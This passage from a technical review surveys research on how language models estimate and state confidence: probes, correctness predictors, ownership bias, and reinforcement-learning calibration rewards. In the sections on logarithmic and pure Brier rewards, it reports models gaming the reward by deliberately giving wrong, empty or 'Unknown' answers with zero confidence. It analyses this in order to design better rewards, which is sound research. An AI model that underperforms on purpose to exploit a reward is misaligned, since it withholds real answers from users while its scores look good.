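To measure how well this shortcut works alone, they altered the training data. They kept each question and the verdict on the model's real answer, but replaced the answer with an incorrect one. If the model had correctly named Canberra, the altered example might show "Sydney" and still have "yes" as the target reply. Every answer in this data is wrong, yet many are labelled correct, so checking the answer is useless and the model can only learn which questions it tends to get right.

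The model trained on swapped answers performed surprisingly well, about as well as the probe (the small network that reads the original model's frozen features), but significantly worse than a model trained on the real answers. So part of the tuned model's performance comes from recognizing the question, and the rest depends on the answer.

The probe may rely mostly on the topic. Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the meaning of a text. The embeddings came from models that had not produced the answers, yet the classifiers did about as well as the probe on written answers to MMLU questions.

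*Generalized Correctness Models* separates the sources of information further by training predictors on three versions of the same data. One version contains only the question, another adds the letter of the chosen option, and the last contains the model's full response. Adding the letter raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for a predictor trained on one model's answers, and by 7 points for one trained on answers from eight models. The paper attributes the further gain from the full response to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But the responses averaged 198 tokens and often included reasoning on mathematical questions, so part of this gain may come from checking the reasoning.

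### One model judging another

Kadavath and colleagues suggested in 2022 that models are best at evaluating their own answers. Kapoor and colleagues found a counterexample: Mistral 7B achieved a higher AUROC than Llama-2 7B at predicting which of Llama-2 7B's answers were correct. However, Mistral 7B is the stronger model, and its wider knowledge could have outweighed any advantage Llama-2 7B had in judging its own answers.

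*Generalized Correctness Models* tests for such an advantage by training Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. Both models have the same number of layers and the same width, so low-rank adapters should work about equally well on them. The table gives the AUROC on MMLU, with and without the response in the predictor's input.

| Predictor | Whose answers | Response hidden | Response shown |
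|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen is the better judge of both models when the response is shown, probably because it answers more questions correctly itself (83.5% on MMLU, against 78.3% for Llama). This advantage is less useful when the response is hidden, and Qwen's lead shrinks.

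To separate general ability from self-knowledge, suppose Qwen has a general lead of g over Llama and each model gains s when it predicts itself. Qwen's lead is then g + s on its own answers and g − s on Llama's. With the response hidden, the leads are 0.031 and 0.006, so s is about 0.01. With the response shown, they are 0.054 and 0.087, so s is about −0.02. The effect of self-prediction is therefore tiny, and it is positive only when the response is hidden.

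The pattern is similar without training. When five smaller models judged one another's answers, Qwen3 8B was the best judge of all five. On Mistral 7B's answers, it had an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral 7B itself.

If correctness prediction doesn't depend on private signals, one predictor can learn from many models at once. *Generalized Correctness Models* trained Qwen3 8B on graded answers from eight models and compared it with eight predictors, each trained on a single model's answers. On MMLU, the general predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866, against 0.825 for the specialised ones, and it did better on every model. Part of the gain comes from having more data, since the general predictor was trained on eight times as many graded answers as each specialised one. But most of that data came from other models, and it would have helped little if each model's errors had to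 be learned separately.

The general predictor also worked on models whose answers were not in its training data. Its AUROC on answers from Phi-3-mini was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers. The two approaches performed almost equally well on Qwen3 32B. In a version trained on questions and answer letters, removing the name of the answering model from the prompt lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. One model can therefore supply confidence scores for others, including closed models whose internal states are unavailable, as long as someone can grade a sample of answers.

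### A small private signal for facts

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that such comparisons can hide private knowledge. The models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A signal that predicts one model's success will therefore usually predict the other's too, even if each model has its own private signal.

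They trained linear probes on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. Each probe took as input the state of one model after it had processed a question, and predicted whether a target model, either the same model or a different one, would answer correctly.

On the full test sets, reading the target's own state gave no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes on questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly. On those questions, the target's own state was more informative for all three models on all three factual datasets, but not on mathematics.

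The factual advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared between 25% and 40% of the way through the network, and grew from there. This fits the idea that the signal reflects an attempt to recall a particular fact, which one model may manage and another may not. The difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on the problem itself, and any model has access to that.

The signal is weak, however. Ashuach and colleagues report an advantage of about 5%, measured as a share of the gap between the best rival probe's AUROC and a perfect score. When they added Qwen3 32B as a rival, the AUROC differences for the three main models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. Combined with the reported percentages, these differences imply that the probes reading the target's own state had AUROCs between about 0.50 and 0.57, barely better than chance.

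The selection of questions also put the rival probes at a disadvantage. Whenever the rival model was right, the target was wrong, so any signal of the rival's own success was misleading about the target's. The experiment is good evidence that models have some private information about factual recall, but it gives little reason to expect that using this information would improve confidence scores, because another model's state was usually just as informative on an ordinary mix of questions.

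### Overconfidence in answers presented as the model's own

A model's confidence in an answer can be less reliable when the answer is presented as its own. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and once with the answer in the user's turn.

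They then measured the model's confidence in the answer in three ways: the probability of the reply "true", a written percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The main experiment covered six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and repeated the procedure for all four options of each MMLU question. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence and ECE were when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

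| Method | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 9.8 |
| Written percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Choice of phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 |

Confidence was higher in the assistant's turn for every model and method. With the choice-of-phrase method, the increase ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46.1 points for Qwen3 30B. On written answers to MMLU, the average increase was between 7.5 and 19.6 points, depending on the method. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was between 7.6 and 22.2 points.

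The researchers call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would produce the opposite effect. The researchers' explanation is that the model implicitly trusts whatever it has generated. But they inserted all four options into the assistant's turn, and the model would have chosen at most one of them. An answer's position in the conversation is therefore enough to raise the model's confidence in it, even if the model never generated it.

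Their remedy is to copy the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for confidence. This requires no training and works with any chat model. However, it may only lower confidence overall, without better separating right answers from wrong ones. The confidences for a question's four options should add up to 100%, since exactly one is correct. On average they added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and to between 135% and 243% in the user's turn. With so much overconfidence, almost any change that lowers confidence will reduce the ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report an AUROC, which would measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

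The wording of the prompts may also contribute, since the prompt for the written percentage referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

Calibration-tuning should reduce this bias without changing the answer, because its loss penalises excess confidence whatever the cause. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test any calibration-tuned models.

### Whether the information is already there

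In the 2024 experiments, the frozen-feature probe did poorly on written answers, which suggested that a model's features need training before they can support good confidence scores. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) argues that models already contain the information but fail to express it.

Each model answered each question 50 times, and a linear probe predicted the share of correct answers from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, and the best probe explained 55% of the variation on new questions. Another linear probe predicted the confidence the model would write down when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. It explained up to 85% of the variation.

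Each linear probe's output rises fastest along one direction in the space of internal states. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy direction and the written-confidence direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost perpendicular, so the two probes' directions were hardly more alike than random ones.

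Comparing a single pair of directions could miss shared structure, because different probes can predict the same quantity. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1 degrees for random sets.

The relationship between confidence and accuracy also depended on the prompt. For this test, Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference in average internal state between high and low cases. The cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions rose as high as 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for confidence and then a solution. In the second case, the states linked to high confidence resembled those linked to low accuracy. The measurements came from the end of the prompt, before the model had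 written any reasoning, so the request for a solution must have caused the reversal, though Miao and Ungar call it "reasoning contamination".

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) starts from the similar idea that doing a task inflates a model's confidence in its performance. It proposes asking for confidence separately. The model reads ten questions and, without answering them, estimates how many it could answer correctly.

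Miao and Ungar use their probe to correct the model's written confidence. The probe estimates the model's accuracy on a question. As the model writes its confidence, they add a multiple of the confidence direction to its internal state, choosing the multiple that should make the written number match the probe's estimate. On competition mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral 7B, and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5 7B.

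This procedure makes the model write down a number that the probe has already computed. Miao and Ungar do not report how well calibrated the probe's own estimates are, so it is unclear whether the steering does more than put the estimate into words. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because the reported confidence is an average over 50 generations per question.

The disagreement with the 2024 result is smaller than it looks, because the probes had different tasks. Miao and Ungar's probe predicts average success on a question before the model answers it, which it can do by recognising hard questions. Kapoor and colleagues' probe had to judge a particular answer, on an exam outside its training data. It's plausible that a frozen model contains readily accessible information about how hard a question is, while judging a specific answer requires further training or, as in Khanmohammadi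 and colleagues' method, richer measurements.

Miao and Ungar also say their finding shows that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong. They did not check whether another model's internal states would predict this model's accuracy equally well. In Ashuach and colleagues' mathematical tests, another model's states did, so the accuracy direction may represent the problem's difficulty rather than the model's knowledge of itself.

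### Transfer to new questions

A confidence estimator is most useful if it works on questions unlike its training data. Kapoor and colleagues tested their tuned models on several kinds of unfamiliar questions. The training questions included almost nothing from the social sciences, but the models did about as well on MMLU's social science subjects as on the others.

Models tuned on multiple-choice questions and tested on written answers, or vice versa, did almost as well as models tuned and tested on the same format. Moving from multiple choice to written answers was harder, and the frozen probe did not transfer well in that direction. But a tuned model that had seen only multiple-choice questions outperformed a probe trained on written answers.

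Another test used SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary questions with questions that have no known answer. The tuned models gave the unanswerable questions lower confidence than the untrained query did, and they remained calibrated on the answerable ones. The training data contained only questions with known answers, so no example had directly taught the models to recognise unanswerable ones.

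The finding that tuned confidence does not depend on answer length comes from MMLU, where answers are usually a few words or a sentence, so it doesn't show how the method would handle an answer of several paragraphs.

Code was the hardest test because the training data contained no programming tasks. The models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode. A solution counted as correct if it passed every test case. The table compares the untrained uncertainty query with the tuned model.

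| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, untrained → tuned | ECE, untrained → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 → 0.800 | 41.0% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 → 0.851 | 70.2% → 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 → 0.702 | 52.7% → 56.1% |

Discrimination improved for all three models, but calibration improved only for Mistral 7B. The Llama-2 result is based on only two correct solutions (3.2% of 62 problems), so its AUROC would have been far worse if one of them had ranked much lower. The two Mistral models solved 17 and 13 problems, so their results are somewhat more reliable.

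A change in the overall success rate can explain why the ranking transfers better than the level of confidence. Suppose half of the answers in the training data were correct, and the tuned model gives an answer a confidence of 0.8. This corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If the same evidence appears on a task where only 3.2% of answers are correct, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = 4 × (0.032 / 0.968) = 0.13

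which is a probability of about 0.12. The same rule turns a confidence of 0.5 into 0.032. This correction leaves the AUROC unchanged, but without it the model is extremely overconfident. Temperature scaling cannot make the correction, because it always leaves a confidence of 0.5 where it is.

*Generalized Correctness Models* found the same pattern with a more recent model and much more data. On TriviaQA, a predictor trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896, which matched the 0.895 of a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself. But its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Using 5% of the TriviaQA data to fit a flexible curve from the MMLU predictor's confidence to the observed accuracy lowered its ECE to 0.031. A tuned model moved to a new task may therefore need only a modest number of newly graded answers to correct its level of confidence, as long as its confidence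 still ranks answers well.

### What people did with the scores

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether better confidence scores help people make better decisions. They recruited 181 participants from the United States online, and each answered 60 multiple-choice MMLU questions. The study had several variants with about 20 participants each, including one without help from a model. In the main confidence variants, participants saw Mistral 7B Instruct's answer with a confidence score that came from the untrained query, a calibration-tuned model or a random number generator.

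Participants who saw the tuned scores agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high. The untrained scores were of little use to participants because most were close together. Participants who saw random scores generally did not adjust their decisions to them. They could probably tell that the scores were useless, since they learned after each question whether the answer had been right.

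However, average accuracy was about the same whichever scores people saw. The scores mainly helped the participants who did worst. The largest difference in the study was between having a model's answer and not having one.

A likely reason is that the questions are hard. MMLU covers subjects such as anatomy and law, up to professional level, and a participant who distrusts the model often has nothing better to go on. Suppose the model gives its answer a calibrated confidence of 0.4. Someone who accepts such answers will be right 40% of the time. Someone who rejects them and guesses among the other three options will be right only 20% of the time, because those options share the remaining 0.6. Yet some participants wrote that they became sceptical or started to investigate when the confidence fell below 45% or 50%. Another wrote that they relied on the model regardless of its confidence when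 they had no idea themselves, which was the better strategy on such questions.

The feedback after each question probably also made the scores less useful, because people could learn how reliable the model was without them. Outside an experiment, users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so confidence scores could matter more. An early version of the study used GPT-3.5 answers that earlier researchers had filtered so that the model did very well in some subjects, and participants accepted nearly all of the answers.

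With about 20 people per variant, the study could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. A stronger test would let participants look up the answers they doubted, so that they wouldn't have to guess when a score was low.

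## Rewards and losses that teach a model to state its confidence

Calibration-tuning trains a copy of a model to judge answers that the original model has already given. A single model can also learn to answer a question and write its confidence next to the answer. Researchers usually teach this with reinforcement learning, the standard way to train models that reason before they answer. The ordinary reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as a test with no penalty for wrong answers does.

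### Correctness minus the Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for miscalibration to this reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

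R = Y − (q − Y)²

At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one receives −0.81. At a confidence of 0.1, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01 respectively.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The first term then averages p. The second is the Brier penalty, which averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p). So

E[R] = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)
= p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the best confidence is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has 30%, reporting those chances as confidence earns an average of 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove both results, so even with the penalty,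 a model can't increase its expected reward by sacrificing accuracy for calibration.

RLCR's penalty changes how much reward an improvement earns. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The binary reward adds 0.10 in both cases. RLCR therefore gives a model less incentive than the binary reward does to improve on questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

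Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, relate such rewards to a quiz with penalties for wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, a blank scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. Suppose t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t), which makes mild penalties more common than harsh ones, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above t. Its average score is then the RLCR reward. A model that overstates its confidence answers when the penalty is too harsh, and one that understates it leaves blanks where an answer would have been worthwhile.

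### How a logarithmic penalty can reward wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, so it might seem just as suitable. With it, a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). The best confidence is still q = p, but the expected reward is now

E[R] = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)
= p − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the outcome, computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and peaks at 0.693 when p is 0.5. The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under each penalty.

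| Chance of being correct | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | −0.225 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | −0.311 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.193 |
| 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.089 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic penalty, the expected reward is negative when the chance of being correct is between 0 and about 0.648. In that range, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

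A reward that gives 1 point for correctness and subtracts a proper scoring penalty can favour a wrong answer, because the penalty also applies to right answers given with low confidence. At a confidence of 0.1, the logarithmic penalty is 2.30 for a right answer and 0.11 for a wrong one. The difference of about 2.20 is more than the point for correctness, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. The Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.01, a difference of 0.80, so the right answer gets the higher reward.

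Let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for a right and a wrong answer at confidence p, and let λ be the reward for correctness. Damani and colleagues state that, in general, a right answer never receives a lower total reward than a wrong one at the same confidence if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds λ. For the Brier penalty, this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic penalty, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed λ is large enough.

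A bounded penalty can also fail if it is weighted too heavily. Doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative below p = 0.5. An unbounded penalty can be safe if it applies only to confident mistakes. The logarithmic score causes trouble because its penalty is also unbounded for right answers given with low confidence. Tan and colleagues propose a hybrid that pays q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Honest confidence then earns p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which rises with p, although the penalty for a wrong answer has no limit as q approaches 1.

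Damani and colleagues tested the problem on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities. It could then predict the next draw or decline by answering "−1" with zero confidence. The model trained with the Brier penalty predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty declined nearly every time, and its ECE and accuracy were both zero.

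They found no such collapse on HotpotQA, a dataset in which the model must combine facts from two of the several paragraphs it receives. Accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic penalty and 62.1% with the Brier penalty. But Tan and colleagues did find a collapse on realistic questions, using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The table shows accuracy on DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset, and on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

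| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| With logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| With scaled-down logarithmic penalty | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

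The logarithmic penalty cut accuracy by about two thirds on the easy HotpotQA questions and by 90% on the hard ones, as expected if the model stops trying to answer the questions it is least likely to get right. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The two groups' results may conflict less than they seem to. Damani and colleagues trained on questions with missing paragraphs but tested on questions with all the information needed. A model that gave up only when a paragraph was missing would have lost little accuracy on that test. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested on the unmodified HotpotQA, the logarithmic penalty lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

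The scaled-down version in the table multiplies the logarithmic terms by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A correct answer then always gets a higher reward than a wrong one with the same stated confidence, as long as that confidence is above 1/203, about half a percent. Clipping the confidence can enforce this limit. But a reward with the right incentives doesn't guarantee successful training. With the hybrid reward, accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was only 33.1%, even though deliberately giving wrong answers never increases the expected reward.

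### RLCR against binary rewards and separate classifiers

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from 2024. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. A third of the HotpotQA questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one, and a third with neither, so low confidence was often justified.

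They also trained models with the binary reward and asked them to state their confidence at test time. As a stronger comparison, they trained a second copy of Qwen2.5 7B to predict which of the binary-reward model's answers were correct, much as calibration-tuning does. The figures for "other tasks" in the table are averages over six datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

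| Training data | Method | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Untrained model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
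| Mathematics | Binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Binary reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy gained from the binary reward and removed most of the overconfidence on the training task. On other tasks, the binary reward made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR improved it. But RLCR's confidence on those tasks still differed from its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average, which is too much for anyone to rely on the stated numbers as they are.

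Whether RLCR does better than the classifier depends on the task. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had the higher AUROC both on HotpotQA (0.69 against 0.66) and on other tasks (0.68 against 0.58). On mathematics, the classifier was clearly better at picking out wrong solutions, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. But the classifier requires a second large model, both in training and in use.

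Averages over several datasets can hide differences between them. The binary-reward model stated 85% to 100% confidence on almost everything, and it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because all the methods were right about 90% of the time there.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the binary-reward model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

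They also tried to improve the analyses on mathematics by first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.18 on other tasks, but accuracy on those tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, which it had apparently learned to do from the mathematics problems. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

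RLCR's effect on calibration varies between models. With OLMo-2 7B, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, against 0.38 for the binary reward. With the newer Qwen3 8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36, a much smaller improvement. For each model, the two rewards gave accuracies within a percentage point of each other.

Stated confidence can also help to choose between answers when a model answers the same question several times. The usual approach is to take the most common answer, but weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy. The confidences were still not fully consistent. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidences in its different answers to a question added up to about 1, as they should, but on unfamiliar tasks the totals were often higher.

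### Rewarding only the confidence

A logarithmic reward is safe if the model cannot change its answer to suit its confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) generate the answer first and treat it as fixed. The model then writes a confidence from 0 to 10, and the training updates apply only to the tokens of this number. The reward is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1. There is no separate term for correctness. To avoid infinite penalties, they clip q to between 0.001 and 0.999.

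The clipping alone would not prevent the problem. At a confidence of 0.001, the two penalties differ by ln 999, or about 6.9, so a correctness reward on this scale would have to be at least that large. With no correctness reward, certainty that an answer is wrong earns as much reward as certainty that it is right, and is much easier to achieve. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this by applying a pure Brier reward to a model's whole output. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they restricted the reward to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

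Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe trained on the model's internal states had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) but also a lower AUROC (0.817).

On each of four other models, the probe had a lower ECE than the stated confidence (0.019 against 0.148 for Qwen2.5 3B), but the stated confidence had a higher AUROC on three of them. These comparisons are imperfect because the two methods used different prompts and so judged different answers. Qwen2.5 3B was right 42% of the time when it also had to state its confidence, but only 25% with the prompt used for the probe.

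The stated confidence transferred better than the probe. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model trained on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.115, against 0.210 for the probe and 0.448 for the untrained model. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.293, no better than before training, although its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The ranking transferred better than the level of confidence, as it did for calibration-tuning.

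The method also works on lists. Questions in QAMPARI have many correct answers, and the model gives a confidence for each item it names. Training on such lists lowered the ECE from 0.532 to 0.082. A model trained only on single answers reached 0.178 on the same task, so some of what it had learned transferred to lists.

Unlike RLCR, this approach can't improve accuracy in the same training run. But it prevents the confidence training from harming the answers, and the designer can use any proper scoring rule without having to balance correctness against calibration.

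### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and RLCR rewards high confidence in such an answer just as much as in a well-reasoned one. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, therefore ask the model for two numbers: its confidence a that the answer is correct, and its confidence r that the reasoning is sound. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

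- λ₁(a − r)² if the answer is correct
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each part. For correct answers, the penalty discourages the model from being much more confident in the answer than in the reasoning behind it. For wrong answers, it discourages confidence in the reasoning that led to them. No grader checks the reasoning, so r depends only on whether the final answer was correct.

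Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on similar problems and on six other datasets.

| Model | Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Binary reward | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
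| Qwen3 8B | Binary reward | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

RL-ARC was better calibrated than RLCR in every comparison and slightly more accurate. But part of the improvement in calibration may simply come from lower confidence, because the extra penalty makes the reward improper. If both weights are λ and the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at

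a = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)) and r = p × a

With λ = 1, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct is therefore 40%. This bias helps when a model is overconfident, as these models were on unfamiliar tasks, but it would harm a model that is already well calibrated.

Two other results fit this explanation. On the unfamiliar tasks, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.54 with either method, so RL-ARC lowered the error without ranking the answers any better. Lee and Lee also removed the parts of the penalty one at a time. The ECE was 0.15 with only the part for wrong answers and 0.21 with only the part for correct answers, about the same as for RLCR, so the gain in calibration came from the part for wrong answers. For Qwen3 8B, however, the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on other tasks, which a general reduction in confidence wouldn't explain.

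### Several answers with probabilities

When a model gives a single answer with a confidence of 0.4, the reader can't tell how the other 0.6 is divided among the alternatives. A doctor considering a patient's symptoms would want to know the alternatives and how likely each is. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write several different answers after one chain of reasoning, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty.

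With three answers, each Brier penalty has a weight of one third, so an answer reported with its true probability p adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct then adds 0.07, compared with 0.01 under RLCR. The model is still rewarded for accuracy, but it has more reason to include unlikely answers. An extra rule requires the answers to be different, so the model cannot collect the reward for the same answer three times.

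The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to give a set of three answers to each question on three tasks. On DDXPlus, a dataset of patients' symptoms with several plausible diagnoses each, a set contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Three separate responses from an RLCR model, which often repeated itself, contained 0.65 and used 1,378 tokens, compared with 510 for the set. The trained model's confidence in its top diagnosis was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for RLCR.

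This breadth came with a less accurate first diagnosis, which was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model. On short programming tasks, however, the first solution passed more often (48% against 27%), and its confidence was better calibrated, though still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.37 against 0.53.

On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the top answer was less well calibrated than RLCR's, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.13. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, which implies that one of the answers must be correct, but the correct answer was among them less than 30% of the time. The reward penalises this, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model produces, and the model rarely produced lower totals. An explicit "none of these" option might help, because the probabilities could then add up to 1 without overstating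 the chances of the listed answers.

### Changing the language-modelling loss

Reinforcement learning needs questions with answers that a program or another model can grade. Two other methods change the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, so the reference text supplies the labels. They adjust the model's token probabilities but do not train it to state its confidence as a number.

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a special "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary. Whenever the model's most probable token differs from the next token in the training text, part of the target moves to the new token. The share that moves is

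λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / highest probability of any token)

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3. Then λ is 0.25, so the training target is 75% "France" and 25% "I don't know". If "France" is instead the most probable token, λ is zero, and an extra term penalises any probability on "I don't know".

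λ measures how wrong the prediction was, although the researchers call it an uncertainty factor. It is close to zero when the model gives two tokens almost equal probabilities and prefers the wrong one, and close to its maximum of one half when the model is nearly certain of a wrong token. The model can therefore learn where it tends to make confident mistakes, but it gets only a weak signal from near-ties.

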